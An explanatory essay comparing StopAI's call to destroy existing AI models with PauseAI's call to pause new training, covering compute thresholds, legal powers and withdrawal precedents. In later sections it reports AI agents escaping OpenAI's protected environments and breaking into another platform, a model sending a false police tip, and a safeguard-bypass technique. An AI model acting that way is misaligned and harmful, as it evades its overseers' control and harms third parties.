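# Should AI models already in use be withdrawn, or only new training paused?

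## What StopAI and PauseAI ask for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build them and sell access to them. Since 2023, a small protest movement has tried to get governments to stop this work, mainly because its members fear that a future system will escape human control and wipe out humanity. The campaigners disagree about what to do with existing models. StopAI, a group from the San Francisco Bay Area, has asked governments to destroy them. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands and now has a presence in more than 15 countries, asks for a halt to training new, more powerful models but would leave nearly all current ones in use.

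Making an AI model and using it are separate steps. A developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The company deploys the model when it makes it available to its own staff or to the public. A training pause stops developers from producing new weights but leaves existing ones in place.

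The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train. FLOP per second, whose abbreviation looks almost the same, measures a chip's speed. The difference is like that between the distance a car has covered and how fast it is going.

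A government that objects to a model already in use has several options. It can block the service at home while the company continues to serve users elsewhere. It can force the company to withdraw the model everywhere but let it keep the weights, so the service could resume the next day. Or it can order the destruction of every copy of the weights, including the developer's, after which only a new training run could produce a similar model. One country's withdrawal order can also affect users abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*.

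### How the two groups came apart

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the older of the two groups, in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name comes from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published that March. The letter asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause did not extend to "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market."

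StopAI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI. According to Morgan (2026), they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), "I kicked them out." The two men wanted to hold illegal protests, and Elmore's side did not. They launched StopAI in 2024, and by October its members were planning a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, as one organizer explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024).

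The break was over tactics, and neither Morgan nor Goldman mentions any quarrel over what to do with existing models. But the two groups' later written positions differ on that question.

### StopAI's proposal

The fullest statement of the demand to destroy existing models is an undated proposal by StopAI, written around the start of 2025 judging by the events it cites. In it, StopAI asks governments to make AI companies shut down everything connected with creating general-purpose models and destroy any that exist, and to ban their development permanently. It defines a general-purpose model as any model at least as capable as GPT-4.

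StopAI proposes that governments, "as a start," destroy every neural network whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. (A neural network is the kind of program behind almost all current AI, and the weights are part of it.) The definition by capability covers more models than this threshold does. As StopAI acknowledges, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a model can match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP of training. An inspector could apply the FLOP threshold on the first day, using a developer's records, but would need to test smaller models to find out whether they meet the capability definition.

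The companies would go too. Governments would disband any firm that exists solely to build general-purpose AI, and a firm with other business would lose the division that does it. On that rule Google could keep its advertising business and would have to close its AI laboratory. The remaining demands include:

- tracking computer hardware the way governments track supplies for nuclear weapons
- a US federal agency whose members must believe that controlling superhuman AI is impossible
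- a ban on the open release of large models
- a ban on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with the destruction of whatever exists already

Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, StopAI answers, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." The first stage would still allow tools for a single field and language models weaker than GPT-4. GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and is well below both thresholds. But because AI-generated text would be illegal, it is hard to see what anyone could do with GPT-3.

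### The 10^12 cap

Because better algorithms will make the 10^25 line obsolete, StopAI wants a second limit, set in advance, of 10^12 FLOP for anything that uses a neural network. It would phase out larger networks gradually "to prevent infrastructure collapse," but says a swift cap would be better than a slow one because it considers collapse better than extinction. It describes the new limit as similar in power to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with 80 teraFLOPs.

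The comparison with Watson confuses speed with total computation. Watson's 80 teraFLOPs is a speed of 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap limits the total number of operations used in training. At full speed, Watson would have reached the cap in an eightieth of a second. A modern AI chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would reach it in a thousandth of a second.

Very little training fits under the cap. As a rule of thumb, training a simple network takes about six operations per weight for each example. A typical beginner's exercise trains a network with 100,000 weights to read handwritten digits by going through 60,000 images ten times. That takes 6 × 100,000 × 600,000, or 3.6 × 10^11 operations, about a third of the limit. An ordinary image-recognition network, of the kind that might look for tumors in scans, performs billions of operations on every picture it learns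 from and would reach the limit within a few hundred pictures. Almost every neural network in use exceeds the limit, including most of the specialized tools that StopAI says it wants to allow.

Even if the limit was meant as a speed, the rule would not work, because it would apply to machines rather than models, and home computers would break it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that counts hardware in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary PC would exceed 10^12 FLOP per second by a factor of 100 or more. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal with much looser limits, sets separate limits for the total computation used in training (10^27 FLOP)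 and the speed at which a model runs (10^20 FLOP per second).

MIRI's treaty is among the strictest anyone has drafted, and it makes a useful yardstick for StopAI's numbers.

| Total operations | What happens there | Time on one chip at 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | StopAI's later cap on all neural networks | a thousandth of a second |
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft begins to require monitoring | about 116 days |
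| 10^24 | MIRI's draft prohibits all training above this | about 32 years |
| 10^25 | StopAI's line for immediate destruction | about 317 years |

Developers complete the last of these by using many chips at once. Ten thousand chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. StopAI's later cap is ten billion times lower than the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. The mistake about units probably explains some of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because people who weigh infrastructure collapse against extinction evidently expected the cap to cause harm.

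It is also unclear how far StopAI still stands behind the document. In an April 2025 press release, StopAI (2025) demanded a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and an end to every project working toward it, adding "That includes the shutdown of OpenAI." The release contains nothing about deleting models. Both founders were gone by the end of that year, and the group's message changed under new leaders. By January 2026, StopAI had pinned a statement to its Bluesky account calling for a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Morgan described the goal similarly a month later. These statements are all about development and neither repeat nor withdraw the demand for destruction.

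### PauseAI's proposal

In the October 9, 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty between all members of the United Nations and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Any country could pause on its own, and the group thinks the United States should, but it does not expect a long pause to hold unless rivals stop too. Developers would need the agency's approval for new training runs above a certain size, with a suggested threshold of a billion weights. The proposal would ban training systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed.

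PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (weights), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The parameter threshold is unrelated to StopAI's figure of 10^12 operations, but both groups use the 10^25 FLOP threshold. StopAI would destroy existing models above it, while PauseAI would forbid training new ones.

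PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* justifies the third condition on the grounds that smaller models can be dangerous too. It concedes that nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. A regulator would therefore have to base its decision on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

PauseAI would keep narrow systems legal, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, which StopAI's cap would very likely ban. The pause would last until developers know how to build the systems it covers safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that making them safe may be impossible, in which case they should never be built. The two groups are therefore closer on how long a ban might last than their names suggest.

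In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) removed the text's comparison with GPT-4 and replaced the third condition with an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, so the threshold stayed at about GPT-4's level. In a version from April 2026, PauseAI (2026) proposes that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system.

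PauseAI's proposal would probably let models already on sale stay in use. Its *FAQ* states, "Almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal," but does not explain the "almost." The group adds there that it does not consider current models an existential threat and that it wants to ban the development of the largest general-purpose systems. But the proposal also has the agency approve deployments, and it allows deployment only once testers have found no dangerous capabilities. A strict reader could apply that rule to products people already use, because a company deploys a model every day it keeps the service running. The February 2025 text labels the clause "Pre-deployment evaluation," which suggests it covers new releases. Neither version of the proposal orders a review of existing models or specifies what should happen if one failed.

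### Both demands in December 2026

When the two groups wrote these texts, GPT-4 was still at or near the top of the field. The leading models are now far more capable, so both demands would have different effects.

StopAI's rule would remove every leading general-purpose model from every major developer. It would also remove many models no longer considered frontier, such as cheap older ones and small ones that match GPT-4 with less computation. Because the definition has stayed the same while ordinary products have improved, a rule that once covered only the most advanced systems in the world now covers most of what people mean when they talk about using AI.

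PauseAI's rule has a different problem. If the line is set at GPT-4, a company could keep selling a model far more capable than GPT-4, but no one, including that company, could train another like it, or even a much weaker one that was still above GPT-4. Raising the line to the present frontier is one way to avoid this, because the pause would then forbid training only models more capable than those in use. PauseAI's recent wording leaves room for this. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, written on behalf of the group's leadership by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, describes the aim as a global moratorium on training "the most capable systems," without giving a number. Hundreds of people who marched in London with PauseAI's British branch in November 2026 also called for a pause in the development of advanced AI, according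 to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

A higher threshold would still leave unclear what counts as new training. Developers often train a finished model a little further to add a skill or correct a fault. MIRI's draft separately prohibits such additional training above 10^23 FLOP, but PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 versions have no equivalent rule. If a company wanted to train a dangerous flaw out of a model it was already selling, the repaired model would exceed the thresholds for total FLOP and capability. On a literal reading, the company could keep selling the flawed version but would have to guarantee the safety of the repaired one before making it.

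## The arguments for withdrawal and for a pause alone

Both groups fear that future systems could cause human extinction. They disagree about how much existing models help bring about such systems, and about what the world would lose by withdrawing those models.

### StopAI's argument

StopAI argues that tests can only show what a system did while it was being observed, but a guarantee of safety must cover everything the system will ever do. The group concludes that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human system will never want something that leads to human extinction, "so we should never build it." StopAI holds this position even if such a system might cure cancer, because there would still be no proof that it was safe.

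On its own, this argument would also rule out bridges and vaccines, since no experiment shows that they will stay safe forever. But if StopAI is right, nobody could switch off a superintelligence and try again, whereas engineers can learn from a bridge that falls down. That is a good reason to demand more than a clean test record before anyone builds a superintelligence. It doesn't justify deleting GPT-4, because GPT-4 is not a superintelligence.

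The second premise in the case for deletion is that AI can help improve AI. General-purpose models can do tasks that nobody programmed them for, including AI research. A model that is good at AI research can help design a better model, which can then help design an even better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. StopAI puts the point of no return at the moment when AI can invent new AI better than the best human expert can, and it argues that campaigners can safely expect that moment too early but not too late.

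PauseAI accepts this last step. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, we should act as if it were the earliest one possible. So urgency can't explain why one group would delete models and the other would keep them. They disagree because they have different views of what existing models can do for AI research.

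### Existing models as researchers

When StopAI wrote its proposal, it had only weak evidence that AI was speeding up laboratories' work. It cited one result in which AI matched the median human expert on some AI research tasks, and another that ranked OpenAI's o3 model as the 175th best programmer in the world. Scores like these don't measure how fast a laboratory is progressing.

Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

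If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies more than half of the increase, AI accounts for more than a quarter of the company's current progress. That is a lot of help, but far from fully automated research. The estimate also covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When Anthropic announced that month that it had met its safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not observations of current models. Even so, StopAI's second premise looks much stronger than it did two years ago.

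A training pause would let this research labor continue. Anthropic could have its models work day and night on better training methods and on experiments small enough to stay under the limit. Losing the large runs that show whether an idea works at full scale would slow the work by an unknown amount, but discoveries would still accumulate. In PauseAI's example of the same problem with hardware, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so developers get 16 times as much after ten years and could use the whole gain on the day a pause ended. Developers might be able to use better algorithms even during the pause, because these could let them train a dangerous new model without exceeding the limit.

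PauseAI anticipated this problem and also supports a pause on the relevant algorithmic improvements. It admits that such a rule would be harder to enforce than a limit on computation, because hardware is easier to trace than software. Unless the model were deleted, inspectors would have to distinguish between using it to fix a shop's website and using it to improve training code, which can look much alike.

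### Harms that need no forecast

Some people want particular models withdrawn for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The center called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It relied heavily on OpenAI's published account of the model's faults. It asked the commission to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4.

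The commission opened an investigation, which became public that July, but never ordered GPT-4 off the market. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had a newer one.

A much more recent lawsuit seeks the same remedy as StopAI. On December 4, 2026, Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Anthropic in federal court in Delaware and asked for the destruction of any Claude models built with its nearly 100,000 copyrighted articles, according to Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic* (2026). Britannica alleges that two models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.7, reproduce its text almost word for word. However, a license fee could probably settle its complaint.

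Complaints about present harm have the advantage of specific victims and dates, but they usually justify something less than withdrawal. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and that children had become addicted to it. Despite these grave allegations, the order Florida requested that September would leave ChatGPT available to adults. It would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

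StopAI's list of current harms is similar. It includes scams, fake videos of politicians, sexual images of people who never consented, and insurers' systems that wrongly deny claims because of biased training data. The group would also let the members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work. Nearly all of these are arguments for banning particular uses. To justify deleting a whole model, someone would have to show that narrower rules fail, or that the model does more harm than good across all its uses.

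### PauseAI's case for looking forward

PauseAI's goal concerns machines that nobody has built. Da Rui and Fournes favor a pause because it is the most direct way to gain time to learn how to keep those machines under control.

PauseAI also writes that people would miss out on AI's benefits if a pause came before the risks were large enough, so "we need to balance the risks with the costs of pausing." It takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear could one day make all AI development taboo, which would leave humanity without AI's help against other existential dangers. In response, it proposes banning only the largest general models and saying in advance when the ban would end. PauseAI does not estimate how much today's chatbots are worth to their users, but its argument requires only that they are worth something and that deleting them would add little safety.

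There is also a political argument for a pause alone. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand." This doesn't settle much by itself, since "destroy them all" is also a single clear demand, so the argument depends on which demand is more defensible. They recall a conference in Brussels at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. A politician in that position can back a limit on future machines without taking anything away from voters, whereas backing StopAI would mean telling them they will lose a tool they already use.

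One point in the same essay supports withdrawal. Da Rui and Fournes note that governments find it harder to restrict AI companies as public infrastructure comes to rely more on their systems. A pause on training alone would let that reliance grow, and each hospital or ministry that came to depend on a current model during the pause would have a reason to oppose later restrictions.

PauseAI makes a more damaging concession in its 2024 proposal, one that exposes the weakest point in the case for a pause alone. PauseAI writes that some runtime innovations "could drastically change what can be done with existing models." These are changes in how people run a finished model, such as giving it more time to work on a problem, connecting it to new tools, or having many copies divide up a job. The weights stay the same, so these changes don't break a training pause. PauseAI suggests banning the publication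 of such methods, much as governments ban illegal pornography. That could keep a discovery from spreading, but the company that made it could still apply it to its own models, which may be the strongest in the world.

### What "shut it all down" means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is among the most pessimistic people in the debate. The title of his March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, sounds like StopAI's program. He had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought it asked for too little.

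He wanted to shut down the large training runs and the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. He also called for tracking every GPU sold and for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used in training, to be lowered as algorithms improved. He did not ask anyone to delete a model or take a chatbot away from its users. Read literally, though, his proposal to close every large cluster would have taken ChatGPT offline, because companies also need large numbers of GPUs to serve their customers.

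*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is also mainly about hardware and research. They want international monitoring of computing power, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and a ban on research into more efficient AI methods.

The draft agreement that MIRI published later that year is clearer about existing systems. It aims to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Larger clusters would move into monitored facilities, where they could keep running existing models. The draft has no general order to withdraw models already in use, though governments could presumably remove one they consider dangerous, because the agreement aims to preserve access only to "safe" applications. So "shut it all down" now covers chips, training runs and research, while chatbots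 in use could mostly stay.

MIRI's tolerance of existing models matters for StopAI's argument because it can't be attributed to optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. To keep existing models from doing AI research, MIRI would outlaw the research, whether people or models do it, and put inspectors where the chips are. Destroying the models adds little if that kind of monitoring works, but if it doesn't, StopAI's position is stronger than MIRI's.

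### Demands made in autumn 2026

Several recent demands fall between the two groups' positions. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists signed a letter calling on governments and companies to cut off internet access for AI models capable of cyberattacks. This rule would apply to existing models but leave their weights intact. How much users would lose depends on what "cut off" means. If it means that a model can't open websites or use online tools, people could still chat with it. If it means that the computers running the model can't have any outside connection, only people on the premises could use it, which for the public amounts to withdrawal.

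On November 12, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from "developing or deploying new AI models," according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The word "new" puts the suit close to PauseAI's position. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, describes the suit the same way in the title of its press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). By these accounts, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would stay available in their present form.

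The legal theory goes further than that, because a judge who accepted it and the plaintiffs' factual claims would have grounds to act against a product already on sale. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are about development. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. California's unfair competition law lets a court forbid a practice that a company is already engaged in, and the plaintiffs write in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that today's frontier systems "are already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm."

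Still, the complaint is mainly about the future. The plaintiffs describe today's systems as the least capable they will ever be and warn that the danger will rise as the companies make them more capable, which is an argument for stopping development first.

OpenAI has already tried a small training pause. In August 2026 it halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release (Liu, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 2026). Some of the work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon. In late September the company said it had paused training of its latest models as reports of rogue agents mounted, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026).

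### Proportionality and the July escape

The best-known of those incidents is a useful test of what each measure could achieve. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, escaped from supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI. They reached the open internet and broke into another company's platform. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI noticed only days later. The Associated Press attributed the attack to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it primarily to a research model that the company used only internally.

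If OpenAI's account is right, withdrawing its products from public use would have done almost nothing to prevent the escape. Destruction could have prevented it, but so could other measures.

| Measure, if in force by June 2026 | Likely effect on the July escape |
|---|---|
| End public access to OpenAI's models | Little or none |
| End all use of its strongest models, in-house tests included | Prevents it, and OpenAI keeps the weights |
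| Destroy its strongest models | Prevents it, if the order covers unreleased models |
| Pause training before OpenAI trains the research model | Prevents it |
| Pause training after OpenAI has trained the research model | None |
| Cut the models off from the internet | Prevents it only if the isolation holds |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI's protected environments were already supposed to contain the agents. Liu reports that the company has since built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors, a small burden compared with deleting the models. But people outside the company have no good way to check whether the system works.

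Another incident from the same month supports StopAI's case more. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic traced such actions to its evaluations and internal use. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so a training pause that began in 2026 would have come too late, and ending public access would not have stopped Anthropic's own tests. To prevent the tip, an order would have had to cover internal use or the weights themselves. But the tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

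Destroying the models looks out of proportion to harms of this size. More than a billion people use AI. If it saves each of them only ten minutes a week, which is an assumption, together they would lose almost nine billion hours a year, about as much as four million people work full-time. A blind person who relies on a model to describe documents would lose far more than ten minutes a week.

StopAI would reply that no number of hours matters next to extinction. That's true, but PauseAI is also trying to prevent extinction. The choice between their proposals depends on how much more risk destroying existing models would remove, and how much less likely governments would be to agree to it.

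Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 20 percent if nothing changes, 5 percent under a training pause, and 4 percent if governments also destroy existing models. The pause alone cuts the risk by 15 points, and the two measures together cut it by 16. If campaigners can ask for only the pause or for both measures, asking for both lowers the expected risk more only if its chance of success is more than 15/16, or about 94 percent, of the pause's. Its chance seems very unlikely to be that high, because destroying existing models would take a product away from a billion people.

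Suppose that existing models could do most AI research by themselves, so that a training pause would only cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent. The larger demand, which includes destroying existing models, would still cut it by 16 points. Destruction would then be worth asking for even if it were only a third as likely to be adopted as the pause. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has not reached that point, but the case for StopAI's position grows stronger as AI takes over more of the research, unless a pause also covers that research or governments lock the models away without deleting their weights.

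## Can a model already in use be withdrawn?

Governments can quickly take a model away from its users. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of a regulator's order, and Anthropic began switching off two models worldwide on the day it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Of the four cases below, only the Commerce Department's order removed a model everywhere, while the other three each restricted a service in one country. None of the four destroyed any model weights.

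| Case | Legal ground | What users lost | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU privacy law | The ChatGPT service | March 31 to April 28 | New privacy notices, an opt-out from training, an age check |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU privacy law | The app, in Italian app stores | From late January, with no end date set | No agreed fix |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Korean privacy law | New downloads of the app | February 15 to April 28 | Changes to how DeepSeek handled data |
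| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US export controls | Both models, worldwide | June 12 to July 1 | A new safety filter |

### How the orders worked

Shortly after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. People there could still use GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and within days an Italian programmer put up PizzaGPT, a website that passed questions to OpenAI's models.

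In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, after the Chinese developer replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people could still open the website. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, but people who already had the app kept it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without their consent. Throughout, anyone in either country could download the weights of R1, DeepSeek's leading model at the time. Running R1 on a private machine would have resolved the regulators' complaint, since no data would have gone to China.

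The Commerce Department's order was different because it named the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. American citizens could in theory have kept their access, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its others running, because sorting users by nationality at short notice is nearly impossible in such a widely distributed product, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

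The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too. But it also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went back to more than 100 American companies and agencies before the general return on July 1. Anthropic could restore the models so quickly because it still had the weights.

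### What users lost

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University, examines how Italy's ban affected programmers' output. It uses hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares the change in Italy after the ban with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered.

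Workarounds probably had a lot to do with the recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a synthetic Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that matched Italy's earlier figures. The real Italy's use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose well above the synthetic one's. They measured this by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger follow-up by the same authors, complicates the 50 percent figure. In its daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, less experienced Italian programmers briefly wrote more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. So it isn't clear that losing ChatGPT made the average programmer less productive. Both papers are also weak guides to a withdrawal today. ChatGPT was only four months old,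 and people had not yet organized their work around it. Italians could also get around the ban by appearing to be in another country, which wouldn't work against a worldwide withdrawal.

Some of the loss is emotional. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and some described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, after two weeks' notice, when only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Despite new protests, OpenAI did not bring it back. A gradual withdrawal with a good substitute is evidently much easier than a sudden one. StopAI's plan would leave no substitute, because it would destroy every model as good as GPT-4.

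### What the law allows

The European Union has the most explicit power to withdraw a model. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." The Commission can first try to settle the matter in talks with the developer. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The power has applied since August 2, 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties. Withdrawal and recall are terms from product safety law and concern whether Europeans can get and use a product. Article 93 does not mention deleting weights, and a company could comply while still offering the model outside the EU.

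The United States has no comparable statute, so the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a license to export a particular item. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals.

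The harder legal question is whether letting someone chat with a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its weights or code, and the department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. The department would probably reply that a rival could train a copy on enough of those answers. That is possible, but people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules don't treat handing over that version as a release. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order on similar grounds, and the order looks vulnerable.

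The administration has since built a more regular framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that the government has not published this framework, so it remains unclear which models it covers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June order as arbitrary and objects that intervening after deployment disrupts customers everywhere. Even Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

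American regulators have made companies delete AI models, but only much smaller ones. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its customers' pictures without proper consent, to delete both the pictures and the resulting models. The commission reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data. Both companies could do without the models. Copyright law also lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, as Britannica wants. But when Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy pirated book files and kept its models.

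All of these deletion powers depend on how a company obtained its data. None would let an agency delete a lawfully trained model for being too capable. StopAI's program would therefore need new legislation, and developers would probably demand compensation for property worth billions of dollars.

### Weights that anyone can download

A deletion order can remove a model from its developer's servers, but it can't remove every copy if the weights are open. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone copy and modify them. Moonshot, another Chinese company, did the same with a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The copies would keep working even if both companies closed. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026)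 argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but that governments can still restrict exports at the right chokepoints.

Hardware is the obvious chokepoint. A government could forbid cloud companies to host a model, make download sites remove it, and inspect large data centers. How much this would achieve depends on how much hardware the model needs. R1 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 670 gigabytes, so it can run on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest monitoring could begin at that scale. With its weights rounded to half their size, R1 runs slowly on a $10,000 desktop computer from Apple. A model of three trillion weights, rounded the same way, would fit on two of the eight-chip servers.

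Serving the public takes far more chips. If one server can produce 3,000 words a second, shared among its users, and a billion people each want 1,000 words a day, they would need nearly 4,000 servers, or about 31,000 chips. That many chips would be hard to hide, and selling access to them in secret would be impossible. A ban on hosting could therefore end most ordinary use of an open-weight model.

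It would do much less about the use that worries StopAI most. Running 1,000 copies as AI researchers, each writing 50 words a second, would take about 17 servers on the same assumptions. Those servers would fit in a few racks and draw less than 200 kilowatts. The experiments would take more computation, but the copies themselves could run in a rented back room. So the hardware reply holds for the public but largely fails for a determined laboratory or government, at least until somebody tracks even small numbers of chips.

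In the United States, a ban on hosting would also face legal trouble. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. According to Harvard Law Review, the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated.

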